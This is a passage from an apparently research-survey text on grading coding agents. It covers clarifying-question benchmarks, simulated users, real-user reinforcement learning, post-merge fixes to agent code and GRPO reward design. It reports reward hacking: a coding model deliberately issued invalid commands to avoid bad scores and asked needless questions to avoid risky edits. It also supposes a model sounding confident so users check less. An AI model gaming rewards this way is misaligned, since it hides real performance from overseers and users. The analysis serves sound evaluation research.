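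*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. There was no significant difference between those who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended the other code, either in how long they took or in the quality of what they wrote. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the AI-assisted code came from developers working with an assistant, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

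## Vague requests: grading whether an agent understood the customer

Code can work well and be easy to change but still do something the customer didn't want. Graders rarely catch this, because tests can only be written once someone has decided what the software should do. Real requests often leave some of this undecided. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of recorded coding sessions, in which developers typically begin with a short, incomplete instruction and correct the agent once they see its changes.

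### One request, two readings

Suppose someone asks the maintainer of `parse_duration` to "accept times like 1:30". This could mean one hour and thirty minutes, or 5,400 seconds, which would suit a person filling in a timesheet. It could also mean one minute and thirty seconds, or 90 seconds, which would suit a running coach. The customer has timesheets in mind, so the hidden test is:

```python
assert parse_duration("1:30") == 5400
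```

An agent that returns 90 fails, although its code does what the request says. Changing the test to accept both answers wouldn't help, because the customer has no use for 90. SWE-bench Pro added missing details to its requests, but adding "hours and minutes" to this one would remove the ambiguity the agent is supposed to notice.

The project may contain a clue that a careful agent could find, such as a help page that uses "2:15" for hours. If it doesn't, only the customer knows what they meant. An agent that guesses 5,400 gets the same score as one that asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness of ordinary benchmarks.

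Sometimes customers don't know what they want until they try the new version. A customer might notice that some colleagues type "1:30" for a minute and a half, and decide that the function should reject the format altogether. The original test would then fail the program the customer now wants.

### Hiding details and waiting for a question

Researchers can test whether agents ask for missing information by withholding part of a complete task, since they know what was left out. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a vaguer version of each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Agents received the full issue, the vague one, or the vague one and a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered only from the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing. The benchmark's usual hidden tests graded the code.

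When the instructions required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. In a second experiment, agents received both full and vague issues and could choose whether to ask. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger one described asking as critical to success.

| Model | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt |
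|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The stronger prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer vague issues but more often asked questions when it didn't need to, and only Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The missing details should have been fairly easy to notice, because GPT-4o removed more code and error messages than people leave out of naturally vague issues.

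The design also inherits the faults of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen sometimes filled in missing details from its training, which makes asking look less necessary than it would be on an unfamiliar project. The pylint-4551 tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which an agent couldn't have learned by asking because the name isn't in the full issue.

HiL-Bench, from Scale AI, has more demanding tasks: 150 from SWE-bench Pro and 150 that require a database query. Annotators added three to five "blockers" to each task, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent must clear up to finish it. For example, the instructions for one task are to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, rewriting it or leaving it to other code. A model compares each of the agent's questions with the list of blockers. It returns the stored answer if the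 question matches one, and "irrelevant question" if not.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share that match a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks six questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 60%. If it had asked 60 questions to resolve the same three blockers, its precision would be 5% and its Ask-F1 about 9%.

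The four models in the April 2026 study solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for the missing details. This is partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 35% of the blockers in coding tasks. If its chance of finding each blocker were independent, it would find all three in a three-blocker task about 4% of the time.

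Every blocker must have one definite answer that an agent can't guess. This rule makes the scores easier to interpret, but it would exclude "1:30", where a guess is right half the time. It also excludes questions that the customer can't answer yet.

### Are agents getting better at asking?

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page lists these results, which appear to be the share of all tasks solved:

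| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |

Opus 4.6 averaged only about 24% in the April study, so the test conditions may have changed since then, and comparisons within the leaderboard are safer. Even there, progress wasn't steady, since Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.6. The best models still do better with full task descriptions. Scale Labs reports a top score of 99.4% on a revised SWE-bench Pro, which provides them. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the 20-point difference is only a rough measure of how much missing information lowers scores.

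Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. Trinh and colleagues showed that such training works by training a small model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a new blocker, lost 0.1 for any other question, and received a final reward for the share of blockers it found. It then asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on coding tasks, which suggests that what it learned was not limited to one field.

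The two numbers in that reward determine when a model gains by asking the customer a question. If a question has probability *p* of hitting a blocker, its average reward is 0.3 × *p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25%. Even without the final reward, a model would gain by asking questions when almost three-quarters of them are irrelevant. A busy customer might prefer a higher penalty for irrelevant questions.

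### How much to ask, and when

Longer projects leave more to ask about. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviews a model that plays the client and has the complete requirements. It then writes the software without further help, and acceptance tests check the result. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks. For two cheaper models, the researchers also measured how much the interview helped:

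| Model | No interview | Interview before coding | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Agents stopped asking questions too soon. In a typical interview, they got full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues also tested understanding by asking each agent 512 questions about what the clients wanted, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't give the agents hints. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents got 3% to 6% of the answers wrong. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, agents explained the requirement correctly but failed the matching tests. A grader that looked only at the code would have counted these coding mistakes together with misunderstandings.

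Asking during the work was less effective. When Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash could question the client while coding, their success rates fell to 26% and 13%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in other long tasks. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value once an agent was 10% of the way through, while answers about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that asked after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked.

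But an agent can also ask too early to know what is missing. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The best time to ask seems to be after reading the existing material and before writing much code. The Claude Sonnet models tended to work this way in *Ambig-SWE*. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

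### A model in the customer's place

Customers also look at the work, complain and add requests. Raghavendra and colleagues built a simulated user that does this for 75 tasks from existing benchmarks. It starts with a vague request, reads the agent's code after each round, and reveals further requirements one at a time. They modelled its manner on the terse, demanding senior developers common in recorded sessions.

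Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got all the instructions at once and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT 5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Opus 4.8's cost per attempt rose from $5.09 to $11.80. Forgotten requirements and ordinary bugs each accounted for about a third of the faults in failed attempts. But in about 12% of the faults, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent was blamed for the simulator's mistake. In one comparison of user personalities, Opus 4.8 scored 22.7% with the demanding user and 29.3% with a more forthcoming one.

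In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded sessions with new agents to stay closer to real people. They could turn only 109 of the 11,260 sessions into tasks they could check. Their simulated user has the original person's messages and a condition for sending each one, and they count how often this user has to correct the agent. A model judge scores the code with a rubric, because fixed tests can be both too strict and too lenient about what the user wanted. Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 63%, and needed the fewest corrections, an average of 1.4 per session. The weakest of the seven models, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded 40% of the time and needed 2.2.

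Four annotators then tried to pick out the real user in pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with the simulator. They chose the simulator 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. A believable simulated user may still be a poor grader. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested the same simulator in *SWE-WhatIf* and found that in 96% of replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. The recorded messages responded to one agent's mistakes, and often none of them fitted what a new agent had done.

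SWE-WhatIf instead uses a model to work out what the person wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the person to raise it. The simulated user then writes new messages to suit the new agent. Kim and colleagues checked it in several ways:

- **Similarity to real replies.** A model judge scored its replies 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user wrote next. SWE-Together's simulator scored 51, and a model that knew only the user's goals scored 26.
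- **Reaction to different agents.** They replayed each session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. The better-behaved agent won 66% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's user. With the three rival simulators it won 51% to 56%, which could be chance.
- **Recognition.** Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

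Even this simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested in 52% of the replays.

Its scoring also rewards agents that need fewer messages from the user. The score is the share of goals met times (messages from the real user + 1) ÷ (messages from the simulated user + 1), not counting the opening request. If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 60% of the goals after three messages from the simulated user scores 60 × 6 ÷ 4 = 90, while one that meets 80% after seven scores 80 × 6 ÷ 8 = 60. That ranking might suit a customer who wants a quick draft, but it would not suit one who needs the whole program.

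By this measure, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on detailed requests and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. On brief requests, they swapped places. Each group had only about 30 tasks, with one attempt per model at each, so chance could explain some of the difference. If the difference is real, a customer who writes short requests could choose the wrong model by relying on a benchmark with full descriptions.

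Larger comparisons with people come from customer service, where an agent helps someone while following a company's rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model behind the simulated user could shift an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

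Such differences matter more in training. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. An agent trained with such customers has little reason to learn to ask, and its reward may not reveal the problem.

### Real users' reactions as the reward

Companies with enough users can use real users' responses instead of simulation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this to train Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Each suggestion shown raises the reward if the user accepts it and lowers the reward otherwise. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for an open-source editor plugin. The system records a success if the user presses the Tab key, and a failure if the user does something else or ten seconds pass.

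The company later extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They release a version of the model, turn users' responses into rewards, adjust the model, check it on ordinary benchmarks and release it again, as often as every five hours. When they compared versions by giving different ones to different users, agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the report gives no margins of error.

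The model also found two ways to raise its reward without helping:

- **Broken commands.** The training system discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue one deliberately and so avoid a bad score. The team began counting these examples as failures.
- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it didn't write couldn't lose it any points. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

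A grader that only counted questions would have recorded the second habit as progress. Researchers have tried to reward only useful questions. *ClarEval* (2026) penalises redundant questions in its scoring, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on which missing details affect whether an agent succeeds.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated environment because they are trying to get something done. This is true of faults that users notice. If a customer types "1:30" into the new timesheet and sees 90 seconds, a complaint will lower the reward. If the customer keeps the edit without trying it, the reward will reinforce the wrong reading. A model that learned to sound more confident, so that fewer people checked its work, could improve both published measures.

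Most reactions also arrive within an hour, long before anyone has to maintain the code. The team expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Changed minds, disagreements and the wrong product

Benchmarks usually leave out customers' changes of mind. When an Upwork client's requirements had changed, Li and colleagues used the final version and kept it fixed. They also left out design work that was hard to judge objectively. In the original conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, and some clients may not have thought of them until they saw part of the software, in which case an interview before coding would not have uncovered them.

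SWE-INTERACT reveals requirements gradually, which may look like a change of mind to the agent, but the final tests existed from the start. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user can drop a request when new facts come up. But it can't add a wish that the recorded person never expressed, and it treats anything that person didn't object to as acceptable.

All of these benchmarks also have a single customer. Suppose a company's accountants want "1:30" to mean hours and minutes, while the coaches at its sports club want minutes and seconds. No test of the function can be right until somebody decides between them. A rubric could check whether the agent noticed the conflict and asked who had the authority to settle it. HiL-Bench comes closest, since 22% of its blockers are contradictory instructions, but each contradiction is always resolved by one stored answer.

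The customer may also be asking for the wrong thing. If employees keep mistyping their hours, a start and stop button might help them more than a new time format. An agent could suggest the button, but a grader built around `parse_duration` would give it no credit. If people used the button and made fewer mistakes, that would be evidence that it was the better product, but the evidence would probably take months to collect. Cursor's measure of which edits survive is a small step towards such evidence, but a feature can stay in the code for years without anyone needing it.

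## Agent-written code in real repositories

A benchmark's tasks are fixed in advance, whereas the next task in a live project depends on what somebody finds wrong or wants changed. Public projects on GitHub now contain enough agent-written code for researchers to follow it after it is merged. Many of these researchers use AIDev, a dataset that identifies agents' pull requests from signs such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent rather than assigning them at random, so a difference in outcomes may come from those choices and not from the code.

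### Fixes after a merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents in 891 popular projects, along with 5,044 by people. For each one, they looked for a candidate fix, meaning a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. When checking for shared files, they ignored those that nearly every pull request changes, such as changelogs.

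Two changes to a busy file may be unrelated, so the candidate pairs needed checking. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716 pairs. A researcher checked 60 of the pairs that the model had called fixes and agreed that 54 were fixes.

Of the 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people using only the months for which they had data on both. In those months, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merged changes. Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of change, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of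 1.10 to 2.39.

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. These figures only show who submitted each fix, and a developer may have found the bug and told the agent to fix it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, counted all later commits that changed agents' code in 215 projects, not only fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of them.

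The higher fix rate doesn't prove that agents write worse code. They may have had tasks more likely to need a second attempt, or reviewers may have checked their work less closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The comparison also rests almost entirely on Codex and Devin, because the shared months included only four changes by Cursor and no verified fixes to Copilot's changes. All the changes predate July 2025, so newer models may do better.

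### Do projects rewrite agents' code sooner?

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) uses more recent data, from May 2025 to May 2026, and tracks every line that agents and people added to 182 projects. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at an 11% higher rate than people's, but the plausible range runs from 15% lower to 45% higher. The difference was clearer for corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, which affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (plausible range 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

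Projects differed greatly in how much upkeep agents' code needed relative to people's. This relative upkeep was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Review may prevent later problems, or projects that skip it may be careless in other ways too. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

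The result for bug fixes also depends on how researchers identify them. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, the rate of bug fixes was 32% lower for agents' code than for people's using keyword rules, but 37% higher using labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keyword rules make mistakes such as counting a commit that only restyles code as a bug fix because its message begins with "fix:". Xia and Miller used a more elaborate method that agreed closely with a person's labels on 100 commits, so their result is less likely to be affected by this error.

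Rahman and colleagues then ran 88 different analyses of how long code lasts. A single Devin pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. Projects changed Devin's lines at a 10% lower rate than people's when that pull request was included, and at a 42% higher rate when it was excluded. When the calculation treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to change significantly sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Only three of those results remained significant after the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot's, tended to last longer than people's.

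Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, looking for reverts (commits that undo earlier work), and found no general loss of quality within 90 days of a merge. The table lists his results beside Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' fix rates.

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
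| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

People had a revert rate of 11.5%, so Codex looks much better by this measure, although it had the highest fix rate of the five agents. The comparison calls for caution because Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of commits to a pull request's most-changed file, and such a commit may have undone something else. Also, at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from projects outside the group that supplied the human changes. Kraishan acknowledges that developers chose which agent to use and for which tasks, so the rates reflect the kind of task as well as the quality of the code.

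*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' test files in real projects covered a wider variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and missing values. But they also contained more of the patterns that can make a test fail at random, such as reading from files.

### What reviewers send back

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have found more faults in the AI-generated code, or they may ask for more when an agent will do the work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

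Approval can also depend on whose name is on the change. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), independent reviewers approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's when the same maintainers handled both. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. In the crewAI project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted under a human author's name, while the same deletion stalled at the approval stage when submitted under a bot account.

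Acceptance rates also depend on the type of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests overall but 92% of those for documentation. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore look better than one that mostly adds features. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a closer comparison, which used pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. Projects merged those made with Claude Code less often than those the developers wrote themselves. This comparison removes differences between developers, but the developers may have given Claude Code different tasks from the ones they did themselves.

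### Projects before and after they adopt agents

Researchers can also compare whole projects before and after their developers start using agents. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Few Pages of Markdown* whether the results differ when a project keeps written instructions for its AI tools, such as coding standards or a list of rules, alongside its code. They first built a four-level scale, the Repository AI Maturity Profile (RAMP), from 441 private repositories at 27 companies. Two thirds of the repositories had no such instructions.

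They then applied the scale to 509 open-source projects from an earlier study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). The measured effects of agents come from these projects, not from the 441 company repositories. For each project, they took the change after its first agent pull request and subtracted the change over the same months in similar projects without agents. Their main results cover "agent-first" projects, which had not used AI code editors before.

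| Change after adopting agents | No committed AI instructions | Committed AI instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |

Complexity rose less in the projects with instructions even though they added more code. The subtraction removes lasting differences between projects, such as their age, but not the effects of other changes that came at the same time as the agent. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use stronger models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had no data on which models the projects used.

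Timing is also a problem. The researchers checked for instructions in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Only about seven of the 182 agent-first projects with instructions had committed them before the month they adopted an agent. Most of the others added them when they adopted the agent or later, perhaps after seeing what it produced.

Complexity clearly increased within each group, but the difference between the groups is not statistically clear. Based on the published standard errors, the estimates of 53% and 27% are only about 1.3 standard errors apart if they are independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe the findings as a source of hypotheses. Writing a few pages of instructions takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway, though these data don't show that it would halve the added complexity.

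### Dependency lists that tests don't check

Most programs use packages of code written by other people. They list these packages, called dependencies, in a file so that another computer can install them. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) tested these lists in a controlled experiment rather than in live projects. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist the same 50 tasks in each of four programming languages, so differences between the agents can't come from the choice of task.

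They ran each program in a clean container and sent any error back to the agent, up to ten times. By the end, between 94% and 100% of the programs worked, depending on the agent and language. A grader that checked only the final result would have found little wrong, but the dependency lists varied widely:

- **Between agents.** For JavaScript, Codex and Gemini agreed on an average of 7% of the packages that appeared on either one's list.
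- **Between runs.** Claude Code attempted every task three times and never produced the same list all three times.
- **Between the list and the program.** In JavaScript, the programs never loaded about 49% of the listed packages, and about 62% of the packages they did load were missing from the list.

Two packages can do the same job, so different lists may both be correct. Many of the missing packages are needed only by other packages, and the installer adds them automatically, although the instructions told agents to list these too. Unused packages are more clearly a problem, since somebody has to keep them up to date and check them for security flaws. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the language's built-in library, Claude Code still added outside packages about 92% of the time. The experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether developers would have done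 better.

A grader could catch some of these faults immediately by comparing the list with the packages the program loads. One run may not load every package the program needs, so the grader would have to run all of the program's main features.

### Why later outcomes make poor rewards

In principle, a company could reward a model for merged code that never needs a fix, but the reward would arrive slowly. Kraishan's measure takes 90 days, and maintenance costs can build up for years. Claude Opus 5.5 came out four months after Opus 4.8, so a reward based on a year of maintenance would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

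Training also needs a score for every attempt at a task, but a project merges only one, so nobody finds out how much maintenance the others would have needed. Fixes are also rare, so a company would need about 1,300 merged changes from each version of the model to tell a fix rate of 3.68% from one of 2.34% at two standard errors.

Even with enough data, much of a reward for code that nobody edits would depend on things other than the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the projects that Rahman and colleagues revisited, found that a file's size and recent changes predicted later edits to agents' code better than the code itself did. The reward would therefore favour work in files that rarely change. It could also teach a model to copy a function into a new file instead of improving the original that everybody uses.

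An edit is not always a bad sign, since people also change code because it is useful and they want it to do more. Counting only bug fixes avoids penalising those edits, but it gives full marks to code whose faults nobody notices. When someone fixes a bug, its cause may be the agent's code, a vague request, a careless review or a later change elsewhere in the project.

Random assignment would remove some of this confusion. A company could randomly assign similar tasks to two versions of a model and compare how often the merged code needed fixing, much as Cursor compared versions of Composer on whether users kept its edits. Differences between teams and tasks would tend to even out, but the company would still have to wait for the bugs to appear.

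## Tests, rubrics and model judges as training rewards

Bug fixes and reverts come too late to guide training, so a developer has to score each attempt soon after the agent finishes it. Anything the score leaves out doesn't directly affect what the model learns. The arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows why.

### What GRPO learns from four attempts

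In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the method compares each reward with the others in the group. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The standard deviation measures how far the group's rewards spread around their average, and the constant only prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

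Suppose an agent tries to fix `parse_duration` four times, and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt a score of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each failing attempt a score of −1. Training reinforces both passing patches equally, even if one is a clean six-line fix and the other rewrites half the file.

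If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, however much the patches differ.

A developer could add a bonus for quality. Suppose a model judge scores the four passing patches 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, and the developer adds 0.2 times each score to that patch's reward. The rewards become 1.18, 1.06, 1.18 and 1.06, with an average of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

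| Attempts and grader | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four pass, tests only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All four pass, tests only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All four pass, tests and judge | 1.18, 1.06, 1.18, 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.06 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Two of four pass, with a judge's bonus for passes | 1.18, 1.06, 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | +1.10, +0.89, −1.00, −1.00 |

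When every attempt passes, the judge alone decides which ones training encourages, even though its weight is only 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.02 would give the same advantages, and the small weight does not reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes. Scores of 0.61 and 0.60, which may differ only by chance, would also become +1 and −1. The judge matters much less when some attempts fail, as the last row shows.

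The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this division introduces bias because it gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts get similar scores. Some developers skip the division. Without it, the judge's advantages in the third row would be only +0.06 and −0.06, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for the tests in the first row.

### Why quality might lag behind test scores

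Rewarding a model for passing tests improves what tests measure. Ye and colleagues more than doubled MiMo-V2.5's score on DeepSWE using GRPO with test rewards alone. Developers could in principle add other qualities to the reward, but researchers offer several reasons why this is hard.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, points out that labelling code by hand takes a lot of work and that the labels go out of date whenever the agent, its model or the code changes. Later bug fixes provide labels without that work, but only after months.

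People also disagree about quality, and a grader can't match two reviewers who prefer different patches. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed readability ratings that nine computer science students had given to 124 short pieces of Java. Their agreement was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experienced developers might agree more, but METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had merged.

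A model can also learn to exploit its grader. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a reward should be practical to run at training scale, faithful to what people want and hard to game, and that most existing graders meet only two of these conditions. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people want. Model judges are also practical and cover more, but a model that keeps improving finds their weaknesses. Expert review covers a lot and is hard to game, but it is too expensive to use at that scale.

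Code quality may still improve without being rewarded directly. Before this training, a model learns from a vast amount of human code, some of it well organised. Companies also train models on people's preferences between answers, which may favour readable code. A model that understands a large project better may also choose better designs for it.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) offers some support for this view. In tests of thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. METR likewise found that maintainer acceptance rose over time. Neither result shows the cause, because companies may also have trained their stronger models for quality. Preference training can also encourage padding. Kadam cites research in which longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained from preference training, although that research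 didn't examine code quality.

### SWE-RM: predicting whether the tests will pass

Researchers first tried to get more information from each attempt than whether it passed or failed. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. It takes the full record of an attempt and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the agent solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

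They then combined this score, between 0 and 1, with the test results. A solved task earned 1 plus the score, an unsolved one earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. Two passing attempts could therefore get different rewards. A Qwen model trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when tests were the only reward. With the reward model alone, it learned quickly at first but then fell behind.

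SWE-RM's training labels were test results. If SWE-RM gives one passing patch a higher score than another, it predicts that the patch is more likely to pass, which may be unrelated to how easy the code is to maintain. The three-point gain is therefore evidence that finer scores help a model solve tasks, not that they improve its code in other ways.

Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model can be useful for picking the best of many attempts but fail as a training reward. They compared two early versions that raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick the best attempt. The agent improved steadily when trained with one of them as the reward, but training collapsed with the other.

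Picking the best attempt requires only that a correct one scores highest, while training uses every attempt's score. The version that failed was worse at telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones, and its scores were poorly calibrated. With well-calibrated scores, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are correct. An agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks, half as many as an agent trained with tests alone.

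Wu and colleagues had the model in training compare its own attempts instead of using a separate reward model. The model was given the reference solution and compared only attempts with the same test result. They limited the bonus from these comparisons so that a failed attempt could never earn more than a passing one. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points over training with tests alone. In these experiments only failed attempts received the bonus, because ranking the passing ones as well gave no further benefit. The bonus therefore rewarded progress towards a solution but not the quality of finished solutions.

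Learned scores and tests seem to make different mistakes. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, used two graders to choose among 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The grader that ran generated tests picked a correct attempt on 43.7% of tasks, the one that only read the attempts did so on 42.8%, and the two combined did so on 51.0%.

### Agentic Rubrics: reading the project before writing the criteria

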